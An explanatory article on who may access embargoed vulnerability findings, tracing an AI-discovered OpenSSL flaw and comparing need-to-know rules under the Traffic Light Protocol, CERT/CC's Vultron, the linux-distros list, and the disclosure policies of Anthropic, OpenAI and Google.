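# Who may see embargoed AI vulnerability findings: how need-to-know rules define access

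## What are embargoed AI vulnerability findings, and what does "need to know" mean?

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that lets someone break the rules the software should enforce, for example by reading private data or running code on another person's machine. An AI vulnerability finding is a report of a weakness that an AI system discovered in other software, or of a flaw in an AI system itself. Publishing the details immediately would inform attackers before users could protect themselves, so people who find serious flaws usually report them privately to whoever can fix them and publish later, at an agreed time. Security specialists call this practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD).

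The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated vulnerability disclosures since 1988. Its *Embargo Management Process Model* defines an embargo as an informal agreement among the participants in a case to withhold publication until a later date. The agreement covers exploit code as well as descriptions of the flaw. It is weaker than a non-disclosure agreement, which binds the parties by contract. CERT/CC considers a separate contract for each case impractical because large cases move fast and involve many parties. Participants may propose a new date while the old one stays in force, but every embargo must end. The embargo sets when the information may be published, and a need-to-know rule limits access before then to those who require the information for a stated task.

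### One finding from discovery to publication

The handling of a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to encrypt connections and check digital signatures, shows who does what. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the flaw on 28 March 2026, according to the company's public record, *ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2 · openssl/openssl*. Calif, a security firm working with Anthropic, checked the finding and reported it privately to OpenSSL's maintainers. OpenSSL's security advisory (2026) dates that report to 27 April and names Thai Duong of Calif as the reporter, but Anthropic's record dates it to 28 May. OpenSSL rated the flaw High, the second-highest of its four severity levels. An attacker could use it to crash a program and possibly to run code.

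Reports to OpenSSL go to a Security Response Team, and in this case Igor Ustinov wrote the fix. OpenSSL's *Security Policy* lets the team work privately with outsiders who can help investigate or test. The team also usually sends details and patches to certain organisations two weeks before a release. These are mainly operating system producers, because many sites run the copy of OpenSSL that came with their operating system and depend on its producer for the update. Such a producer is a downstream distributor, meaning that it packages or builds on someone else's software and must pass the fix on to its own users. On 2 June OpenSSL (2026) told the public only that new versions would appear a week later and that the worst problem they fixed was of High severity.

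OpenSSL published the advisory and the repaired versions on 9 June, 43 days after the private report. The developers of Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, issued corrected packages the same evening, according to Ubuntu's *USN-8414-1 OpenSSL vulnerabilities* (2026). Advance notice is meant to make such a quick release possible, though Ubuntu did not say when it had received the patch. Administrators then had to install the packages and restart their machines. Anthropic published its full technical analysis on 17 August, 69 days after the advisory. Its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, generally leaves 30 days between a patch and the full details so that users have time to install the fix. Starting in January 2027, the policy shortens its disclosure deadlines.

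CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* names the main roles. Here Claude was the finder, Calif the reporter and OpenSSL the vendor, or maintainer. Everyone who runs the library is a deployer. Some cases also have a coordinator, a third party that manages communication among the others. A reporter might bring one in when a flaw affects many vendors or a dispute breaks out. One organisation can hold several roles, and CERT/CC has at different times held all five.

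### Flaws that AI finds and flaws in AI models

Existing practice suits the OpenSSL case well. An AI system found the flaw, but the flaw was in ordinary code with a known maintainer who could write a patch. Releasing the patch gave the embargo a natural end.

A flaw in an AI model may have neither an obvious owner nor a complete fix. CERT/CC once handled a weakness common to all classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, a standard method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors. Someone can craft inputs that make any such classifier give the wrong answer. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes how CERT/CC staff had difficulty deciding whom to tell. The inventors of the training method had not deployed the affected systems, and another paper from them would not fix any product. Developers of the affected products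 could act, but nobody had a list of them, and an outsider often cannot tell whether a product contains such a model.

In prompt injection, a model reads text from an outside source, such as a web page, and follows instructions hidden in it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that no product an organisation buys will remove the risk, and that careful design and operation can only manage it. An embargo that lasts "until the patch ships" might therefore never end, so the participants have to choose another date or event to end it.

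*FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, identifies two further difficulties. Models behave probabilistically, so it is hard to judge whether a flaw is present or whether anyone has exploited it. A single flaw also often affects several models or providers, so rival companies may all have a claim to know about it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would route reports by subscription. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports tagged with its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to reports tagged as affecting cybersecurity. Meta could respond by changing the model, but the agency would receive reports whether or not it had any part in the repair, which is a much looser idea of need.

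AI products also contain plenty of ordinary software. A bug in the server code around a model usually has an owner and a patch, like any other software bug, and access to it should be handled as in the OpenSSL case.

### What a finding contains

A vulnerability finding consists of several pieces of information. CERT/CC's *Providing Useful Information in a Vulnerability Report* asks reporters for the exact versions affected, how they found the flaw, its likely impact, and any date by which they intend to publish. It also asks for a proof of concept, meaning code or instructions that demonstrate the flaw, and ideally a suggested patch. Other items are added as the report is handled, such as an identifier in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. In the OpenSSL case, the public received these items on three separate dates.

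| Item | What it gives a recipient | When the public received it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Knowledge that a serious flaw awaits a fix | 2 June, with no word on where it lay |
| Release date | Time to plan for the update | 2 June |
| Identifier | A common name for the flaw | 9 June |
| Affected versions | A way to tell who is exposed | 9 June |
| Patch | The repair itself | 9 June |
| Technical cause | An understanding of the error in the code | 9 June in outline, 17 August in full |
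| Proof of concept | A means of reproducing the flaw | 17 August, as written steps without working code |

People need different information about a vulnerability for different tasks. An administrator scheduling staff for the day of the update needs only the date and the severity. A distributor needs the patch and enough explanation to test it, and the maintainer needs nearly all the information.

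A patch can stay restricted even after publication. OpenSSL gave its fixes for two old versions, 1.1.1 and 1.0.2, only to customers who pay for premium support. The mere existence of a flaw can also be worth keeping secret, since attackers who learn of it know where to start looking. CERT/CC's examples of a leak include a social media post that mentions finding a vulnerability in a named product and gives no other detail.

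Anthropic has built a public ledger on the same principle of separate release. For each finding, the company assembles a file with the project, the cause, the steps to reproduce the flaw and other details, and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short string that changes if anything in the file changes, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) sets out the order of release. Before the maintainer has heard of the flaw, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Once the report has gone out, Anthropic adds the status, the severity and the date of discovery. It adds the project's name, the type of bug and the identifier when the disclosure window closes. Readers can then compute the hash of the published file and check it against the ledger.

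### What counts as a need

The phrase "need to know" is most familiar from government secrecy. One definition in the *need-to-know* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as a decision by an authorised holder of official information that a prospective recipient needs specific information to carry out official duties. Fraunhofer's *Need To Know* gives a wider definition that covers processes and systems as well as individuals, so software can also have, or lack, a need to know.

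A person can be trustworthy without having a need to know. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Need-to-Know*, a guide for staff with security clearances, explains that a clearance alone does not entitle its holder to see any file. The holder must also need the information for their work. The person asking has to justify the request, and the person holding the information has to ask enough questions to judge it. Someone who has left a project for another post has no "need" to keep up with it, however reliable they are. The guide also warns against putting a document on a computer network merely because everyone on the network has clearance.

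The same reasoning applies to software flaws. A respected cryptographer has no need to know about a flaw if nobody has asked them to review the patch. Seniority doesn't create a need to know either. The chief executive of an affected company may have to approve an emergency shutdown, and would need to know the severity and the date to do so, but is unlikely to need the proof of concept. General interest is the weakest reason for access, since almost everyone in computer security would find an unpublished flaw in OpenSSL interesting.

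No government official grants clearances in an ordinary disclosure case, so the participants decide for themselves who needs to know. CERT/CC suggests that they keep asking what to do with the knowledge and who else needs to know what, and when, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* uses this test to decide when to tell each party. Whoever must write the patch hears early, because others cannot act until it exists. Distributors and deployers can hear later. Participants often label what they send using the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to show how far a recipient may pass it on.

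### Why each added recipient is a risk

OpenSSL's *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020) explains that telling distributors early protects more users from the first day, but every additional recipient raises the chance of a leak. Corresponding with each recipient also takes maintainers' time, and the patch may change several times while recipients test it, which prolongs the period of secrecy.

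CERT/CC illustrates how the risk of a leak grows with the number of parties to a case. If each party independently has a chance *p* of leaking, the chance that at least one of *n* parties leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, the risk is about 1% for ten parties, 10% for a hundred, and 63% for a thousand. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component. On the same assumptions, the risk of a leak would have been about 81%.

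The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and CERT/CC concedes that the real probability is hard to measure. It also varies by party, because a large vendor may involve dozens of employees and a company new to disclosure may not know what an embargo requires. Many leaks are simple mistakes, such as an email copied to the wrong person or a careless remark at a conference. CERT/CC considers a short embargo more reliable than limiting how many people know, because reaching every affected vendor often means telling many people anyway.

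Need is the right test because every recipient, however trustworthy, adds some risk of a leak, while only those who can do something useful before publication add any protection. The hard cases are parties who could do something useful, but mainly for themselves or their own customers. CERT/CC raises this as a question of fairness, asking why one service provider should hear early and be able to shield its customers while its competitor has to wait.

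### A daily question

Embargo managers could once treat each case as an exception. In 2020, OpenSSL said its previous High-severity flaw was from 2017. AI systems now find flaws much faster than people can process them. Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard of what its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the company had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. The May figures, which Coopersmith (2026) reported to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, were 1,596 vulnerabilities, 281 projects and 97 patches. Over the 164 days between the two counts, disclosed findings rose by about 21 a day and known patches by about three.

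Not all of the 4,458 findings without a known patch are real vulnerabilities that are still secret. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those may be false alarms. In other cases, the disclosure window may have closed with no patch. Anthropic also removed many duplicates from its November totals, so the comparison with May is approximate.

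By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, yet only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were duplicates or problems that a maintainer would be unlikely to fix. But Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it and the firms lack capacity. The finder and an outside firm already have the details of those bugs, while the maintainer, who has the clearest need to know, does not.

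## How do established disclosure rules decide who is admitted?

Once a report reaches the maintainer, somebody has to decide who else may read it before publication. Nobody designed the usual rules with AI finders in mind, and their criteria differ. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) limits access by organisation. CERT/CC considers what each party does in the response. The linux-distros mailing list, a private channel for producers of Linux operating systems, has a fixed membership.

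Hosting companies are a hard case for all of these rules. They usually can't repair the software used by the websites they run for other people, but they may be able to block attacks on those sites. On 29 November 2025, Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React, a programming library for building web pages. The flaw let an attacker run code on an affected server without logging in, and it received the highest possible severity score. According to React (2025), the developers had a fix by 1 December and began working that day with hosting providers and other open-source projects to check it and set up temporary defences. They published the flaw on 3 December and told users to update immediately rather than depend on those defences.

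The developers did the same with two less serious flaws a few days later. They notified hosting providers on 8 December (React, 2025). The providers had defences running by 10 December, and the public received the patches on 11 December. In both cases, companies that had not written the patch knew about the flaws two or three days before everyone else.

### Access by organisation: the Traffic Light Protocol

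Security teams had used the labels of the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) for years before the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) published a formal version in 2016. The current version, TLP 2.0, dates from August 2022. Under the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, a sender first chooses the recipients and then picks a label to match. TLP therefore governs how recipients may share information further, but offers little help in choosing the first recipients.

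FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines three terms that determine who may see information under each label. An organisation is a group whose members formally belong to it and follow its common policies. Its clients are the people or bodies that receive cybersecurity services from it, so someone who buys insurance from a company isn't its client in this sense unless the company also looks after their security. A community is a group with common goals, practices and informal trust, and it can be as large as all the cybersecurity practitioners in a country.

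TLP:RED information is only for the individuals who receive it. Someone who hears it in a meeting may not repeat it to a colleague who was absent. The label is awkward for a finding that still needs a patch, because an engineer who received the finding couldn't show it to a tester.

Under TLP:AMBER, recipients may share a finding within their organisation and with its clients, but only with people who need to know it to protect the organisation and its clients and prevent further harm. A bank that receives a finding may therefore show it to the staff who run its servers. It may not show it to another bank that runs the same software, because CISA excludes peers in the same industry unless they are also clients. An outside programmer who could improve the patch is not entitled to see it either, because need to know is limited to protecting the recipient's organisation and its clients.

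An organisation may share TLP:AMBER information with those it protects, but it needs the source's permission to share it with an outside firm that protects it. CISA gives the example of a company that pays another firm for its cybersecurity. The company may not forward the information to that firm without permission, even if only the firm can act on it. CISA's reason is that the firm could share the information with its other clients, and they with theirs, until it had spread as widely as the much looser TLP:GREEN allows. The source can give permission each time, make a standing agreement, or add a caveat that lets the firm use the information for that one customer.

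In version 2.0 of TLP, FIRST added TLP:AMBER+STRICT, which keeps information inside the recipient's organisation and excludes its clients. Under version 1.0, a sender who wanted this limit had to write it out. Guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ) further restricts access within the organisation to members who need the information to protect themselves or prevent further harm.

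CISA separates using information from sharing it. A company that holds a finding under TLP:AMBER+STRICT may use it to protect its subsidiaries, as long as it doesn't share the finding with them. For example, it could block an attack on a subsidiary's network but not explain why until the finding is published.

FIRST allows "organisation" to cover all the members of an information-sharing group, which might mean hundreds of competing companies, so TLP:AMBER+STRICT could release a finding to all of them. CISA reads the term more narrowly and says the group's managers must ask the source before passing such information to members. A sender who cares about the difference should name the organisation, since FIRST lets the source add restrictions that recipients must follow.

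TLP:GREEN allows sharing throughout a community but not through public channels. If the sender doesn't say which community, recipients may assume it means everyone who works in cyber defence, which is far too many people for a serious unpatched flaw. TLP:CLEAR puts no limit on sharing and suits a finding whose embargo has ended. CERT/CC suggests combining the labels with a deadline, so that a case is TLP:AMBER until an exact time and TLP:CLEAR afterwards.

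TLP is not legally binding, and FIRST makes the sender responsible for ensuring that recipients understand the labels and can follow them.

### Access by role: CERT/CC's rules

CERT/CC's most detailed admission rules are in Vultron, a protocol meant to help many organisations handle the same case. CERT/CC describes Vultron as a research project that isn't ready for production use, so the rules show CERT/CC's reasoning more than anyone's obligations. CERT/CC's disclosure policy, which is in force, is shorter and looser.

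Vultron uses capitalised words as internet standards do. SHOULD means a participant needs a good reason to do otherwise, and MAY means the choice is open. CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* makes the finder a participant automatically, because they already know about the flaw. All known vendors of affected software SHOULD be participants. Coordinators MAY be participants, and so may other parties "when necessary and appropriate". CERT/CC's examples are deployers, subject-matter experts, and government agencies that regulate an industry or protect critical infrastructure.

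Whoever invites a newcomer must first propose the existing embargo, which the newcomer SHOULD accept. The inviter SHOULD NOT send the report until the newcomer has accepted. The newcomer may ask for a different date only after accepting the current one. This order stops someone from reading the report and then refusing to keep it secret. It also means a company has to agree to the terms before it can see how badly the flaw affects its products.

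CERT/CC advises participants to agree on an embargo early, while the group is small, and to present it to each newcomer as already settled. A newcomer's own disclosure policy can affect when the others tell it about the flaw. If a vendor publishes everything it learns within seven days and the embargo has three weeks left, the others might wait two weeks before telling it. CERT/CC recommends similar treatment for parties known to leak findings or pass them to an adversary. In the extreme case, such a party learns of the flaw only when the public does. Trust therefore affects when a party is admitted as well as whether it is admitted, and CERT/CC acknowledges that participants will disagree about whom to trust.

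#### Why CERT/CC looks beyond those who can write the fix

Some organisations follow a simpler rule and tell only those who can directly help develop a fix, usually the vendors of affected products. CERT/CC accepts this rule for straightforward cases, such as when one vendor knows its downstream vendors and can coordinate with them directly, but considers it inadequate in several other situations.

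Some flaws affect many vendors in different industries, who may release software in different ways and at very different speeds. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes a group of Android apps that failed to secure their connections properly. CERT/CC identified more than 23,000 of them and coordinated with thousands of vendors. Many of the developers had made the same mistake independently, so no single patch could repair all the apps. Each vendor could fix its own product, but somebody had to find and contact them all. A coordinator does that work without writing any code, so a strict rule that admitted only those who can fix the flaw would exclude coordinators.

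CERT/CC also points to flaws in systems that matter for critical infrastructure, public safety or national security. Power station operators may be unable to repair their control software, but they can prepare for an attack or disconnect a vulnerable machine. Finally, vendors may need outside help to understand a flaw's consequences, since the people who know most about it sometimes work elsewhere.

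CERT/CC's arguments draw on long experience, but it gives no count of cases in which a narrower rule did harm. It also has a stake in a broader rule, because admitting only those who could write the fix would exclude CERT/CC from most cases. Its arguments are still persuasive for a flaw that affects thousands of vendors, but weaker for an ordinary library with one maintainer and a handful of distributors.

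#### Different information at different times

An admitted party may not be told everything immediately. Those who write the patch are told first, and several stages may follow, as in the Android supply chain. The developer of a component fixes it, Google adds the fix to Android, the phone manufacturer adapts it to its own version, and the mobile carrier tests the result before customers receive it. The component's developer needs the full report at the start, while the carrier can do little with a description of the faulty code and instead needs a finished update to test and a date to prepare for.

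In CERT/CC's outline of the disclosure process, deployers normally take no part in writing the fix and receive the advisory when the public does. But CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines a deployer as anyone who must install a patch "or take other remediation action", and some of those actions don't require a patch. CERT/CC therefore says that infrastructure and service providers are sometimes told early, if they can put defences in place before a fix is available. Early notice is especially useful when the flaw threatens the systems that would deliver the patch. CERT/CC also warns that these arrangements can become so complicated that a leak is practically certain, at which point the participants might as well publish.

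CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which governs its real cases, leaves more to the staff's judgment. To be admitted, a party generally has to be able to contribute to the solution and have a trusted relationship with CERT/CC. The policy names vendors, often including those whose products are not vulnerable, as well as community experts, sponsors, and critical infrastructure sites that CERT/CC believes to be at risk. Sponsors fit badly in a rule based on role, because paying for CERT/CC's work is not part of the response, and the policy doesn't explain why they are included. Infrastructure sites seem to qualify because they are in danger, whether or not they can help anyone else.

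### Access by membership: the linux-distros list

The linux-distros list is a pre-disclosure list, a standing group that receives embargoed findings before the public does. Openwall, a security project with its own Linux system, hosts it. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* names 20 members, including Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu, Amazon and Microsoft. A wider list, distros, adds the producers of four other systems. A reporter can reach every member through one address, but Openwall first asks reporters to consider what the recipients could reasonably do before publication.

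Embargoes on the list may last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers fewer than seven. According to Openwall's statistics, a flaw in the cloud software OpenStack spent 11.7 days on the list in early 2026, and a group of flaws in AppArmor, a Linux component that restricts what programs may do, spent slightly more than 14.

#### Getting onto the list

The researcher who runs the list, known as Solar Designer, announced its membership criteria in June 2017. Solar Designer (2017), in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*, invited the community to suggest changes. There are now nine criteria. A member must:

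1. actively maintain a Unix-like operating system that makes substantial use of open-source software;
2. have users outside its own organisation;
3. have at least a year's public record of fixing security flaws within ten days of their publication;
4. do more than rebuild another producer's system, or show that membership would let it release fixes sooner;
5. take part in the relevant public communities;
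6. accept the list's policy;
7. help with the list's work;
8. handle encrypted email; and
9. have someone vouch for at least one of its representatives.

Most of these criteria test whether early notice would help the applicant's users. An extra week of notice makes little difference to users if the producer takes months to release fixes. An applicant that only repackages another producer's system may have to wait for that producer's fix anyway. Openwall also expects applicants to follow oss-security, the public mailing list where the same flaws appear after their embargoes end; a producer that ignores those reports has no good reason to receive them early.

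Members also have jobs to do. For example, Ubuntu has the main responsibility for reviewing and testing proposed patches, and Amazon for watching public channels in case a flaw leaks or someone else finds it.

The criterion on rebuilding proved hard to apply soon after Solar Designer published it. In July 2017, CloudLinux, which makes a Linux system used mostly by hosting companies, applied to join the linux-distros list. It took many of its components from other producers and modified only some of them. Solar Designer (2017), in *linux-distros list membership application*, was inclined to accept but asked whether CloudLinux would release fixes sooner only for the components it had modified, and what would happen to the rest. CloudLinux is now a member.

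Large companies aren't guaranteed a place on the linux-distros mailing list. In October 2023, someone from a company that described itself as one of China's largest cloud providers asked to join. The company had its own Linux system and wanted time to prepare updates. Solar Designer (2023) told the company in *How can I join the linux-distros mailing list and become a representative?* to publicly address each of the criteria, and said it might or might not be accepted.

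Applicants to the linux-distros list make their case on oss-security, so outsiders can read the arguments even though the findings stay private. The list has nine membership criteria, but the final decision is fairly informal. In *linux-distros list membership application* (2023), Solar Designer explained that he would normally accept an application if his own review found that it met the criteria and nobody objected. He asked others to review this one because he was the applicant, on behalf of the security team of CIQ's Rocky Linux. That team is now on the list.

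#### Sharing inside a member organisation

A place on the list gives an organisation much less freedom than TLP:AMBER would. Openwall subscribes individuals, each with their own encryption key, and won't send findings to an address that forwards them to a whole group. A subscriber may inform others on the team that produces the operating system if they need to help get the flaw fixed for the system's users. The only other permitted reason, reserved for rare and extreme cases, is that they need to help protect the infrastructure most essential to those users' security, through changes that reveal as little as possible. Anyone the subscriber informs must first agree to the same terms.

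Openwall translates this into TLP terms as TLP:AMBER with further limits. Members may not tell the rest of their organisation, their clients or their customers, or even give them an unexplained fix, because the fix itself conveys information. This is stricter than TLP:AMBER+STRICT, which limits sharing to the organisation. FIRST's definition of TLP:AMBER mentions risks to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved, but Openwall interprets these as risks to the users of members' systems. A member therefore can't justify sharing a finding by pointing to a risk to its own business.

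In July 2017 the members discussed how these limits applied to their bug trackers. One had suggested keeping embargoed flaws as private entries in a public tracker. Solar Designer disliked the idea and preferred text files. He knew many members were probably already entering the flaws into their own trackers, often on systems shared with other teams. He considered banning this, but was sure many members wouldn't accept it. A milder rule would have let members enter a flaw only once they were reasonably confident it affected them.

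John Haxby (2017) of Oracle replied in the same discussion that Oracle did enter relevant flaws in its tracker, and that a team sometimes has to work on a flaw before discovering that it is irrelevant. He thought only people with an actual need to know should see such entries. If everyone in a company could open the tracker, he wrote, an embargoed flaw in it "might as well be public". He thought this should be obvious but wondered whether the policy should state it.

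Solar Designer called the comparison with publication an exaggeration, but agreed that a tracker open to other staff would break the list's policy. He was reluctant to add the example to the policy because more examples would follow and make it long and repetitive. He had instead linked to the internal rules of Gentoo, another member, as an illustration. The current policy still states the principle without mentioning trackers. Both men had a point, because the staff who can open a tracker are a smaller audience than the whole internet, but most of them have no part in the repair. The same question arises whenever a team puts an embargoed finding into a shared system that other staff can search.

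#### Findings the list does not cover

The list accepts only flaws in open-source software, so it would not take a weakness in a commercial AI model. Many flaws that AI systems find in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, may never reach the list either. The kernel's developers now require reporters to treat bugs found with AI help as public from the start, according to It's FOSS's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*. The fix goes to public mailing lists while the code that triggers the bug stays private. Openwall generally sends flaws with a public fix to oss-security, so the list's members would get no early notice of them.

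### How the rules treat a hosting company

Suppose a researcher reports a serious flaw in a web library to its maintainer. A hosting company can't write the patch, but it could recognise and block attacks on its customers' sites. Established disclosure rules differ in the rights they give the hosting company.

| Rule | Can the company receive the finding? | Can it block attacks on customers' sites before publication? | Can it tell those customers? |
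|---|---|---|---|
| TLP:AMBER | Yes, from the source or from a recipient whose client it is | Yes | Only clients who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Yes, but only from the source or with its permission | Yes | No |
| Vultron | Yes, as an optional participant | Yes, if the participants admit it for that purpose | Only if the participants agree |
| linux-distros | Only if it also produces an eligible operating system | No, without the reporter's approval | No |

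Under TLP, whether the company may be told depends on who contacts it. The researcher, as the source, may tell it directly. The maintainer received the finding under TLP:AMBER and may pass it only to clients. An ordinary open-source project doesn't provide cybersecurity services to hosting companies, so the company normally wouldn't be a client, and the maintainer would need the researcher's permission to tell it. Once told, the company may warn clients who need to protect themselves. Customers who buy managed security from it are clearly clients, but under FIRST's definition it is uncertain whether those who only rent server space are.

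CERT/CC would treat the company as a deployer. If the company also supplied its customers with software containing the flaw, it would be a vendor as well, and its claim would rise from MAY to SHOULD. As a deployer alone, it has a good case if it can act before most sites have installed the patch. But it would need to know what an attack looks like, which may be more sensitive than what a deployer needs to schedule an update. CERT/CC's usual advice to tell deployers later doesn't determine how much this company should receive. Under the policy that CERT/CC actually applies, staff would also have to decide whether blocking attacks contributes to "the solution" and whether they trust the company. They might not trust a small host that had never worked with CERT/CC, even if its defences were excellent.

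On the linux-distros list, blocking attacks for customers doesn't count as a need to know, so a company that only hosts websites can't join. Amazon and Microsoft sell hosting and are on the list, but only through the teams that produce their Linux systems. Those teams aren't allowed to tell colleagues who run the hosting business, and the exception for essential infrastructure doesn't cover customers' websites in general.

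This strictness can leave a company's hosting customers exposed for up to two weeks to a flaw the company already knows about. But it also keeps the number of informed people small and prevents a large host from using its Linux team to protect its customers before a competitor can. The reporter can still explicitly approve wider sharing or contact hosting companies separately.

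## What do AI developers' own rules say about access?

When an AI system finds a flaw, the AI's developer has the details before any maintainer or coordinator does, and decides who sees them next. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a policy for flaws they discover in other people's software. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI uses the phrase "need to know" in its policy, so readers have to infer the access rules from what the companies write about staff, outside recipients and exceptions.

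### Access inside the company

Google has the strictest published rule. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, explains its practice in an FAQ last updated in July 2025. Before publication, normally only the team's members and a few Google security engineers who work with them part-time can read a report. The team doesn't warn Google's product staff early, even though they rely on some of the software it examines and could protect themselves sooner. Project Zero admits that this can be awkward at the office, but it wants Google to meet the same expectations as everyone else. It also argues that a head start would achieve little, because other people find most of the flaws that vendors patch, and Google has to be good at installing those patches anyway.

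If the flaw is in a Google product, the product's developers receive the report as any other vendor would. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of the team's reports, suggests that these developers get no special leniency. On 3 November 2026, it listed six reports that had passed their deadlines without a fix, five of them about Google's Android system or Pixel phones.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws found by AI agents as well as by people. A security engineer reviews each report before it goes out, and a program manager keeps the records. OpenAI corresponds through a dedicated mailing list that only certain employees can read. But a member of the disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI uses the affected product, and if it does, the company will "engage appropriate teams". OpenAI doesn't explain which teams these are, or what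 they may do before a patch exists.

There is a reasonable case for this check, because an employee who runs the vulnerable software may need some of the information to switch off a feature or watch for attacks. However, the check gives OpenAI a head start over everyone else who runs the same software. Project Zero denies Google's staff that advantage, and the linux-distros list denies it to most of its members' colleagues.

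Anthropic's policy for vulnerabilities that Claude discovers has no rule on internal access. In it, Anthropic says that a human security researcher has generally reviewed each report, but not who else in the company may read it. The policy also doesn't mention the outside security firms that check many of the findings. Anthropic may have an internal rule that it doesn't publish. The company says the open-source projects it scans support much of its own infrastructure, so its server administrators could benefit from early knowledge of vulnerabilities, just as OpenAI's could.

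### Outside recipients and exceptions

Project Zero sends its reports to whoever is responsible for writing the fix. By default, it refuses requests for copies from organisations affected by the flaw, and it asks vendors not to share reports unnecessarily. It says that sharing under embargo has led to more risk of leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Under this rule, a hosting company would normally not be told about a flaw, even if it could block attacks.

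Since July 2025, the team has tried to help such companies in another way. Willis (2025), announcing the trial for Project Zero, described a delay between a component's maker having a fix and the companies that build on the component including it in their products. To shorten this delay, the team now announces each report within about a week. The notice gives the vendor, product, report date and deadline, but no technical details. For example, the public list shows that the team reported a flaw in libhevc, a video-decoding library, to Ittiam Systems on 29 October 2026. A phone manufacturer that uses libhevc can't see what the flaw is, but can ask Ittiam when to expect a fix.

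Willis argues that the notice doesn't materially help attackers, since everyone knows that complex software contains flaws. CERT/CC is more cautious and counts a social media post that merely names a vulnerable product as a leak. The notice treats competitors equally, because they all learn the same few facts at the same time. Google also uses it for Big Sleep, its AI system for finding vulnerabilities. Willis doesn't say whether Project Zero's limits on internal access and sharing with third parties also cover Big Sleep's findings.

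OpenAI keeps reports private by default and usually publishes them only with the maintainer's consent. But "in certain circumstances" it may inform "appropriate third parties" without that consent. These are bodies that help to receive, analyse or spread vulnerability information, such as CISA and national computer emergency response teams, and they may be inside or outside the United States. OpenAI may inform them as well as the maintainer or instead of them.

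Telling third parties about a flaw privately is useful when a maintainer ignores a report or refuses to act, since one uncooperative project shouldn't be able to prevent every warning. But OpenAI doesn't limit private disclosure to those cases. It lists circumstances in which it may publish a flaw, such as evidence of attacks or a maintainer who can't be reached, but gives no similar list for telling third parties privately. It also doesn't promise to tell the maintainer who else has the finding. Its examples of third parties are all official or coordinating bodies, but a private security company also analyses vulnerability information and could fit the description.

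OpenAI also sets no fixed date for publication. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI's models may find more complex bugs, which could take longer to fix properly. This is considerate towards maintainers, but it means a third party could hold an unpublished finding for a very long time.

Anthropic is more specific about time than about people. Its policy names four kinds of recipient:

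- Vendors and maintainers hear as soon as possible.
- An outside coordinator may hear if a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days.
- "Affected parties" may hear before publication when the same problem runs through many projects.
- "Defenders" receive details publicly when the deadline passes or a patch comes out.

The first two are clear. "Affected parties" probably means the other maintainers whose code has the same problem, because Anthropic promises support to every maintainer in the same sentence. A hospital that runs the code is also affected, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the term includes it.

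The word "defenders" doesn't really restrict access, since attackers can read anything that Anthropic publishes for defenders. Google similarly promises in its company-wide policy to share details "in public with the defensive community". In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity pointed out another problem with an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic promised defenders details as soon as a patch appeared, but also said it would generally wait 45 days after the patch before publishing full technical details. It has since shortened the wait to 30 days and kept both statements. They are compatible if defenders first receive an outline and later the full analysis, as happened with the OpenSSL flaw, but Anthropic doesn't say so in the policy.

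All three companies allow exceptions to their rules. Project Zero's exceptions mostly concern timing. Google had extended the team's deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases, including one of 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors. Anthropic may change its deadlines for security reasons or for exceptionally complex repairs. OpenAI reserves the right to deviate from any part of its policy and adds that nobody may rely on it. A maintainer who objected to OpenAI's choice of third party would have no right under the policy to block that choice.

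These policies cover flaws in other people's software, and Anthropic sets the deadline for those it finds. For flaws in its own systems, Anthropic has instead asked researchers who report through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, not to tell any third party that the flaw exists until the company confirms in writing that they may. This could be awkward if a flaw in an Anthropic model also affects a competitor's model, because the researcher would need Anthropic's agreement before warning the competitor.

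### Project Glasswing

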